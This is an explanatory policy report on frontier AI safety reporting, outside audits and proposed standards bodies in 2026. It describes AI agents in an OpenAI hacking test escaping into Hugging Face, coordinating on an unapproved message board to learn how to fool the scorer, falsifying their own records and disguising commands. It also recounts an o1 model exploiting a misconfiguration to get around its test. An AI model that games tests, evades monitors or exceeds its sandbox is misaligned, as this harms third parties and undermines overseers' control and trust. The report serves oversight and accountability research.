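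SaferAI publishes its reasoning for all 780 of its judgments, which makes them easier to challenge. But it has a more direct conflict of interest. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write the safety framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company. G42 came third, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The graders may have been generous, or the framework may have done well because its advisers knew what a good one should contain. SaferAI also based its criteria on its own model of risk management, so companies that manage risk differently but equally well may score too low.

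The safety gradings by SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute aren't fully independent. The Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence when it assesses safety frameworks, although its own reviewers decide the grades. If SaferAI overlooked an important commitment, both organizations could make the same mistake.

The transparency index comes from a research centre within Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which has a paid membership programme for companies. Kevin Klyman, a lead author of the index, took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues say the team had settled the scores before he left and that another author reviewed his work. These ties probably matter less than a subtler bias towards companies that cooperate. Companies that prepared their own reports and worked closely with the researchers scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures how much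 effort a company puts into taking part.

### What the reports still left out

In its index, the Future of Life Institute found three omissions at almost every company. No company had run a human uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, on the flagship model assessed. Almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. Developers also said little about the risks of using new models internally. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to internal use, and it said outsiders had not finished their tests until after "some period of broad internal use".

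That admission is a good example of useful disclosure. It makes OpenAI look worse than companies that said nothing, although those companies may have done the same or waited longer. A rater that penalized OpenAI for it would discourage other companies from making similar disclosures.

In evidence collected for its 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute also found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. OpenAI told the institute that it had incident response plans, staff on call and the ability to withdraw a model quickly. It had used that ability to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users too much.

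### The Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 index covers evidence up to 3 June. OpenAI ranked first in the risk assessment category, partly because it ran a wide range of tests and used outside testers. Just over a month later, one of OpenAI's tests got out of control.

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents in an OpenAI test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and moved to contain them. OpenAI published the report on 26 August, the same day METR published its outside investigation.

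The victim told the public about the attack four days before OpenAI realised its agents were involved. The response plans OpenAI had described the year before could do little during that time, because a company has to know about an incident before it can respond. A legal deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident has the same weakness, because it gives a company with poor monitoring more time than one that notices immediately.

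Counting from 20 July, a first report would have been due on 23 July under the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour rule, on 25 July under the EU code's five-day rule, and on 4 August under California's 15-day rule. The public waited 37 days for the full account, which was published on 26 August. That date doesn't show whether OpenAI would have met any of the deadlines, because the required reports would be confidential.

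California's law might not have required a report, because of its condition about death or injury. The state could try to rely on the rule about models that deceive their developers, since METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages on a board OpenAI had not approved. It would have to prove that the messaging was deception and that it revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI might reply that the law exempts tests designed to provoke such behaviour, though this test was meant to assess hacking.

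The EU code would probably have covered the attack as a serious cybersecurity breach, but the Commission could not enforce the AI Act's safety duties until August. The FRONTIER Act fits the attack best because it does not require an injury, but its sponsors introduced it only on 23 July, the day a report would have been due.

An OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. California's definition would probably miss this incident, because reading or copying health records can do lasting harm without injuring anyone. The EU code and OpenAI's proposal to California might cover it, depending on how the agent got in and what it took. Under all of these rules, the developer would report to officials in California, Brussels or Washington, although the people who most need a warning would be in Australia.

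Anthropic's incidents also took time to become public. On 30 July, the company disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

### Had earlier reports given a warning?

Earlier model reports had described similar behaviour. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (2024) described a hacking exercise in which a fault prevented the target computer from starting. The model scanned the network and found that a configuration mistake had given it unintended access to a service that controlled the test machines. It used that service to start a new copy of the target that printed the answer.

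Bengio and colleagues warned in February 2026 that it had become more common for models to exploit loopholes in their tests. OpenAI's safety framework also listed dangers such as models acting autonomously for long periods or undermining safeguards. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI the highest mark of the 12 companies for classifying known risks.

A careful reader could therefore have known that an OpenAI model might try to get around the limits of a test. To judge whether it would succeed against a real company, the reader would also have needed to know how well OpenAI isolated its test systems, how many agents it ran together, and how quickly its staff would notice an escape. Delaney and colleagues ask for much of this under "opportunity" in their template. The state laws let companies decide how much of it to disclose.

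OpenAI disclosed an embarrassing result in its o1 report. Anyone building a test could have learned from it, but nobody was required to build stronger barriers because of the disclosure.

### Do published grades change behaviour?

No good experiment has tested whether safety reports make AI companies behave more safely. Restaurants offer a simpler case, where researchers have compared places that introduced public grades with places that did not.

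In January 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in their windows. Inspectors scored each restaurant out of 100, and 90 or more earned an A. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared the county with the rest of California and concluded that the grades had reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. Inspection scores rose, and customers became more sensitive to differences in hygiene. Jin and Leslie argued that customers switching to cleaner restaurants could not explain the whole fall in illness, so restaurants must also have improved their kitchens.

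The study became a favourite example for supporters of disclosure. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined it in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, using more hospital records and new data on reported illnesses. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before the grades began. Suppose a county normally has 1,000 admissions a year and an outbreak raises the number to 1,250. When the outbreak ends, admissions fall by 20% even if restaurant hygiene does not improve.

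Ho and his colleagues then applied the same method to other counties in Southern California that had not changed their grading. They found the same apparent benefit there, so the Los Angeles grades can't have been the cause. This is a strong objection to the 20% figure, but it doesn't prove that the grades had no effect. Restaurants may have made smaller improvements that hospital records would not reveal.

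In an earlier article, *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten places. Almost every restaurant in San Diego got an A, which made the grade nearly useless to customers. In New York, a restaurant's grade poorly predicted how it would do at its next inspection. Inspectors there also had to spend time on disputes over grades, which left them less time for serious health hazards.

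AI companies have more ways to influence their results than restaurants do. A restaurant has to admit a public inspector, who assigns its score, whereas a frontier developer usually chooses its own tests, runs them and writes the report. If it's uncertain whether grades made restaurants safer even with public inspectors, there is little reason to expect much from published AI reports unless someone can check them and act on the findings.

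## Who checks the reports

Developers that let outsiders check their work usually choose the outsiders themselves, and so far have mostly chosen small research groups such as METR and Apollo Research. In 2026 these groups got much more access to the companies than before, partly because of alarm over the Hugging Face breach, but the companies still set most of the terms.

### How an outsider would check one claim

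Tarnfield reports that its model broke into a test network in 3 of 40 attempts. An evaluator first has to decide which claim to check. Anyone with the log file could confirm the number in an afternoon, but customers want to know whether the model can break into real networks. That depends on what the model can do with better tools and whether the safeguards would stop it.

A large claim usually rests on several smaller ones, which may not be equally strong. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misconduct was very low but not negligible, but it found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments.

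Evaluators also need access. For an earlier review of an Anthropic report, METR (2025) received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. At Tarnfield, an evaluator would need the logs of every run, because the 14 successes are in a file not mentioned in the model report. Interviews help because an evaluator can use documents to answer only the questions they think to ask, while an engineer might mention the better tools in passing.

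The evaluator then repeats the test, both in the ordinary set-up and with better tools, to see whether the results are similar. It should also keep some test material secret, so that the company can't tune the model to it. In a pilot by AVERI, an auditing institute, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", according to Google DeepMind staff quoted in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

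Before the work begins, both sides should agree on what the evaluator may publish, because an evaluator that has just found something embarrassing is in a poor position to negotiate. Companies need a chance to correct mistakes and protect real secrets. METR sent participating companies a draft of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) a week before publication, as notice rather than for approval. But it had also offered them a "silent exit", and it acknowledges that its need for good relations with companies affected which redactions it contested.

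Finally, someone has to receive the finding. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and a summary or redacted version to the public. A bank choosing a supplier needs to know about the 14 successes but doesn't need the attack tools. If only Tarnfield receives the finding, it can improve its safeguards, but the bank gets no warning.

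### Four levels of assurance

A company can truthfully say that outsiders checked its model, whether they spent an afternoon with a log file or six months in its offices. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence readers should place in an audit. The last column of the table shows how they apply to Tarnfield.

| Level | What it requires | Status in January 2026 | A claim it might support |
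|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and looks mainly at a particular system | The best current practice; proposed as the starting point for frontier AI | This version of the model succeeded 14 times out of 40 with these tools |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a wider look at risks across the company | Proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers | Tarnfield's records show no worse result that it left out, and its staff followed the testing policy |
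| AAL-3 | The auditor takes still less on trust, across the company's systems, procedures and risks | Not yet feasible | Tarnfield's records of its tests and internal models are essentially complete |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out any deception that would matter to the conclusions | Not yet feasible | Tarnfield has not hidden a more dangerous model or falsified its logs |

A high level means that the findings are reliable, even if they show that the company was reckless.

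Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures, disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. An audit's conclusions would lapse when the facts behind them changed. If Tarnfield gave its agents a new way to reach the internet, for example, last month's finding about how well it contained them would no longer count.

The proposal comes from people with a stake in it. Miles Brundage, who previously led policy research at OpenAI, runs AVERI, and his co-authors include staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Auditors gain work from rules that require audits, just as developers save trouble by avoiding them. That is a reason to examine the proposal's details, but it is right on the basic point that an auditor who sees only what the company hands over can't promise that nothing is missing.

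### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach is an example of a fairly ambitious outside check from 2026. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, carried it out. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes its terms and findings.

On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. The first six covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and why, whether they hid their actions, and how they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, which was whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour.

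Under the agreement, the investigators also could not assess whether the breach was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned remedies were adequate. In November, California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general said the breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". His allegation concerns whether there was a wider pattern, which METR had agreed not to investigate.

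OpenAI also chose the dates the review covered. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say it officially began on 26 June, but almost everything they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. Agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May and kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but neither was in the review's scope.

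OpenAI originally allowed the investigators two days on its premises. It invited them back twice, for a total of six days, and this greatly improved the evidence. On the first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had, from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board.

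The investigators checked whether the larger set was complete by taking 100 random messages from the board and trying to trace each one to an agent in the transcripts. They concluded that agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the activity. A sample of 100 is enough because, if 5% of the messages had come from missing agents, the sample would include at least one of those messages more than 99% of the time.

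An internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, but the investigators could not query it. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and could request more data, but they could not search the company's systems themselves.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens (word fragments) long, too much for the investigators to read, so they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis. OpenAI supplied about $400,000 worth of computing credits, though METR took no payment. The same model accounted for about 5% of the attackers. In one case, it summarised an agent's deceptive attempt to change Hugging Face's code without making clear that the act was malicious. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they were not confident that they would have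 noticed.

The roughly 1,200 agents on the unapproved message board had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. They seemed to want to find out how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. They had already worked out how to generate correct answers, but believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed.

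The test had contributed, because 30–40% of its target programs were impossible to break into in the required way, which led agents assigned to them to look for ways to cheat. Agents also experimented with falsifying their own records, whereas auditors usually worry that the company will do so. About 7% of the transcripts contained commands that an agent had disguised as different ones, though only in small trials.

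OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 direct excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, so the investigators paraphrased others. They were free to describe the scope and terms, and they state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected their judgment when drafting and redacting.

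A commenter on the forum LessWrong argued that no other industry would call a report like *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* independent. The commenter wanted AI investigators to have the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after an accident. The criticism of the investigation's terms is fair, but the report did not simply protect OpenAI, which let the investigators publish findings that embarrassed it.

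The investigation was probably a little above AAL-1 by Brundage and colleagues' definitions. It used a lot of non-public evidence, but it covered one incident and relied on OpenAI to assemble the data. It also did not verify OpenAI's own account. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* mentions METR's work, but the investigators did not see the report before publication and were not asked to confirm it.

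### The promise of employee-level access

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the same day that his company would follow, and promised evaluators "employee-like access".

According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic began on 15 October to give six METR staff company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval. Anthropic can ask them to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model design.

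METR may also say publicly what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the decision. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes METR as the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can still publish without permission, while those in the bottom tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish. Anthropic compares the top tier to the inspectors that regulators station permanently in large banks. But unlike a bank, which can't remove its inspectors, Anthropic is giving METR access voluntarily.

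A separate METR report on Anthropic shows how much redaction can matter. After an 11-week investigation, METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR as saying that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk.

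Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. The second reason is serious because publishing details that speed up AI research could increase the danger the report warned about. A government agency could still have read the full version without publishing it.

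OpenAI's progress has been slower. Between 21 July and 11 August, before Altman's pledge, it let one researcher from METR and one from Redwood test its system for monitoring agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators could not reveal where OpenAI had redacted the summary, though they expected more openness in future.

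On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms.

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it may interview and can withhold information |
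| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | One training run; a broader review of monitoring still needs an agreed scope |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of whether models behave as intended | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027; no public results on models used only internally |
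| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training to find and fix unwanted behaviour | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

OpenAI also approves the members of the research teams in many cases, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

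Apollo's interview rules show how such limits could work. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. These protections are useful, although the most important fact might still stay private.

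OpenAI can therefore limit a check through access, time, scope and publication. Limits on scope are probably the hardest for readers to notice, because readers may not think to ask about something the contract never covered. They can see that a visit lasted six weeks, and an evaluator can mark a redaction if its contract allows that. According to thezvi, none of the four assessments tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The assessments may find serious problems in OpenAI's models, but a company would need an auditor with a wider scope to prove that it keeps its commitments.

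### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, shortly before it announced the assessors. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the dismissals came in the week before 9 October and that two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach.

The researchers say that OpenAI used a pretext to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outsiders. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In a post quoted in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. He said it gave him no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni said that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups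 and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company told the Wall Street Journal that their misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group and that it had not fired anyone for raising safety concerns. It also said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter, which asked it to keep working with outside evaluators.

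Neither side has published enough evidence to settle the matter. OpenAI could be right that the employees broke its rules, and it may have legal reasons for not describing what they shared. But an employee who hears only that a colleague lost his job over his contact with METR will probably be careful about what to tell the next evaluator. Clear written rules on what staff may discuss would reduce that fear. Apollo's agreement requires the assessors to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them without being pre-approved by OpenAI. This may protect secrets, but it also lets OpenAI learn who wanted to talk.

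### Checks that don't depend on an invitation

The embedded evaluators are in these companies because the companies agreed to let them in. The White House accord of 29 September did not change this, because its commitments are voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and the Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. When asked whether it was binding, President Trump said it was "morally" binding, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

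OpenAI says the work of its four assessors supports its commitment under the accord to have its safety controls independently assessed. Apollo and Transluce will examine some of those controls, but the four groups are studying separate questions, and their combined work won't be an audit of the whole company. The accord doesn't let outsiders sue OpenAI to require a wider audit.

State laws may eventually give outside checks more force. Illinois will require large developers to commission independent audits from 2028. In California, SB 813 deals with independent verifiers and AB 1405 deals with a registry of AI auditors. A registry can help a buyer or an official see who audits a company, but it doesn't require the company to open its files. An industry body also plans to certify auditors.

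The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, can demand documents and testimony. On 30 September, a senior official confirmed that the agency was investigating AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive conduct. NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs* cites a Reuters report that the agency was also expected to examine METR. Inc. Russia, citing the Wall Street Journal, says the FTC will ask METR for information.

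Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the FTC has since confirmed sending subpoenas to the two companies, and that an unnamed source said demands to other organisations would follow. The agency has not publicly confirmed sending METR a demand. None of these reports accuses METR of wrongdoing, and a request for information would not imply any.

Such a demand could help the public, because the FTC might obtain evidence OpenAI kept out of METR's published report. But it could also make later investigations harder. If companies expect an evaluator's notes to reach a regulator, they may show the evaluator less, at least while they can choose what it sees.

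## Who writes the standard

OpenAI defended the limits on its four assessors partly by saying that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet. An auditor checking Tarnfield's report would have the same problem until somebody decides what counts as a good test and which results a company must show. During 2026, companies and officials proposed several bodies to set these standards. The bodies differ in who sits on the board, how many votes a rule needs to pass, and whether a public authority can overturn it.

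The table includes two older American bodies that people cite as models for self-regulation: FINRA, which oversees stockbrokers, and INPO, which inspects nuclear power plants.

| Body or process | Status in early December 2026 | Who decides | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Operating | Directors from the member companies | No public authority |
| EU code of practice | In use | Independent experts, after comments from companies and others | The European Commission |
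| Hassabis's standards body | Proposed | A board that includes independent experts and open-source representatives | The US government |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned; launch unconfirmed | Not settled | No public authority, under the reported plan |
| FINRA | Operating | A board on which public members outnumber industry members | The Securities and Exchange Commission |
| INPO | Operating | A board of nuclear power executives | Nobody can rewrite its standards, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can impose its own and close a plant |
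| Amodei's federal agency | Proposed | Government officials | Congress and the courts |

### An association of the firms

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists six directors, one from each company and none from a government, university or consumer group. Most work on policy; OpenAI's director, for example, is its head of national security policy. To join, a company must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a record of safety work and intend to contribute. Elon Musk's xAI was the only major frontier developer outside the group in July 2026, according to the South African news site TechCentral.

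The Forum can't fine anyone, but its papers could influence what companies disclose. In March 2025, it proposed three tiers for reporting biological tests: findings to publish, findings to share only with trusted experts, and findings to keep private. This resembles the differential disclosure that Kolt and colleagues proposed, except that the companies' own association decides what goes in each tier. Two months later, another Forum paper described an "emerging industry consensus" on when a model's biological abilities call for more safeguards. Under SB 53, large developers may have to address such a consensus even though no official has approved it.

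Companies have good reasons to want a body of their own. Their engineers have run the tests, and they may tell one another about a weakness that they wouldn't mention to a regulator or a campaign group. In March 2025, the Forum's members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's founding companies also set up a research fund with philanthropists, and it supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that regulators can now use.

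But nobody on the Forum's board has the job of asking for a result that all six companies would rather keep private. If each company had a figure like Tarnfield's 14 successful break-ins out of 40, they could easily agree that set-ups differ too much for such figures to be worth publishing.

### Seats, votes and vetoes

Putting outsiders on a board helps only if they can win a vote. Suppose a board of 13 has seven independent members and six from companies, and it considers a rule that developers must report their best result under any set-up. If a simple majority is enough, the independent members can pass the rule without company votes, but only if all seven agree, so the companies can block it by persuading one of them. If the rule needs nine votes, any five company members can block it, so the companies have a veto despite being a minority.

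The voting rule also doesn't settle who chooses the independent members or who writes the first draft. A Tarnfield executive might count as independent two years after retiring. If Tarnfield's engineers prepare the draft and the board meets four times a year, the board will probably keep most of their wording.

In a multi-stakeholder body such as the Appia Foundation, someone is more likely to object to a vague item on the reporting form. But Tarnfield can send an engineer to all 20 drafting meetings, while a consumer group's only technology specialist may attend only three. If members decide by consensus, each has a veto, which favours whoever is happiest with the existing disclosure rules, usually a company that wants to withhold information.

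The EU instead had independent experts draft its code of practice. About a thousand participants commented, and the Commission assessed the result. Model developers had their own workshops, so they still got more of the drafters' attention than most participants did, but they had no vote on the text. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants roughly the same limit, with developers giving input on a standard but not writing it.

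### Google's proposal and Hassabis's essay

The plan for an American self-regulatory organisation took shape quickly. According to a Lawfare article, its author suggested a federally supervised one in April 2026, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal AI governance in June. Google chose the self-regulatory model, which Walker (2026) presented on 25 June in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* as a middle way between over-regulation and no regulation.

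Google has proposed a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization (FARO). Industry would fund it, a federal agency would supervise it, and independent and industry representatives would govern it. According to Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, FARO would set safety standards, review companies' procedures and oversee audits before a model's release. The article's objection is that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem. FARO would deal with serious risks to national security or public safety, and existing laws would cover everyday uses of AI. That division is sensible for a loan-scoring program but works less well for a chatbot that encourages a teenager to harm himself, because the chatbot may run on a frontier model whose developer will know things about it that an ordinary consumer regulator doesn't.

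On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, published his own version, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. (He gave up that role in August and is now the company's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).) He proposed a standards body that would choose the benchmarks that make a model "frontier-class" and work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test these models for cyber, biological and other dangers. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. If the dangers became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

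The makeup of the board is less certain than most accounts suggest. Hassabis wrote that it would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives, but a board of twelve with only two such members would fit that description. The promise of an independent majority comes from Axios' interview with him, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He also told Axios that he wanted the body running by the end of the year.

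Other details are also loose. Companies would share models "up to 30 days before release", which sets no minimum, so a developer could comply by sharing its model three days before release. The developers would help design the first tests, though the body would later write secret ones to stop companies from tuning their models to the questions. The tests might become compulsory, but Hassabis says only that companies would be "encouraged" to publish model cards, so the public could learn little about a model beyond the fact that it had passed.

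*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the plan and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. This agreement among competitors might be a warning sign of capture, or it might show that they had all recently seen what can happen without such a plan. In June, the government had put two new Anthropic models under export controls days after their launch, and Anthropic disabled both worldwide. Restoring access took about two weeks of negotiations, which had no established procedure. Any developer, including a careful one, would benefit from a predictable test.

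### The plan for a body under the SEC

The Trump administration was considering something similar. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator. It would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, but President Trump had not yet seen it. It was unclear which tests the body would require, who would fund it and what the SEC would do.

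The SEC seems an odd choice to supervise tests for bioweapons. Kahn says it is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. This is an overstatement, because other agencies supervise similar bodies for futures traders and the electricity grid, but the SEC has the longest experience. Its authority covers securities, however, so Congress would almost certainly have had to pass a new law to make AI tests compulsory in the way that FINRA's rules are.

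The plan would have given Wall Street firms, as well as AI companies, a larger part in setting safety standards, and this feature deserved more attention than it got. Banks buy AI models and worry about hackers who use them, so a bank's representative would have wanted to see Tarnfield's 14 successes. Banks would have been less useful on biological weapons, where they have no special knowledge and no more to lose than anyone else.

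The plan then stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the plan, and the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government got further involved. Companies had therefore both promoted the idea of a supervised body and helped to stop it.

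### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic carried on without the government. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

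The September accounts of SAFA describe a plan with no chief executive, settled membership or announced powers, and they rely on unnamed sources for nearly everything beyond OpenAI's confirmation. An unconfirmed report in October said the companies had founded it. As of early December, it is safer to treat SAFA as still planned. A legal entity may well exist by now, since registering one is quick, but that would not mean anyone had adopted a standard.

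Under the plan, according to 李, SAFA would support outside testing before release and write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. It would also specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and certify independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this, though some members of the group doubted that it had the resources to keep up.

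The rules for incident reports may be the most important item on that list. As with SB 53, a definition that counted only events with deaths or injuries would leave out most of the escapes of 2026. Under the reported plan, the companies whose agents escaped would set up the body that writes the definition.

The working group had discussed well-known people for senior posts, including former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers included METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, an adviser to CAISI who also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Nobody had yet approached some of them, so the list is weak evidence of who will serve. If SAFA certifies auditors and METR wants to be one, Barnes shouldn't help decide what an auditor needs to know.

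李 reports that SAFA's first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, though the standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry worried that open-source developers would have little say in the rules. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that a new organisation would solve much, because companies and politicians sometimes create one mainly to respond to public concern.

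### FINRA and the agency behind it

The three companies took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. In 1938, Congress first let associations of brokers regulate their members under SEC supervision, and a merger of two regulators created FINRA in 2007. A firm that sells securities to the public generally has to join. FINRA writes rules, licenses brokers, inspects firms, and can fine or expel them.

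Suppose an AI body worked in the same way and wanted developers to report their best result under any set-up. Its board would vote on the rule and send it to a federal agency. The agency would publish the draft, let Tarnfield and its customers comment, and then approve or reject it. If Tarnfield later broke the rule, the body could fine it, and Tarnfield could appeal to the agency and then to a court. Tarnfield's engineers might still persuade the drafting committee to settle for a vague field labelled "result". But the agency could ask why the wording had changed, and it could amend the rule on its own initiative, as the SEC can with FINRA's rules.

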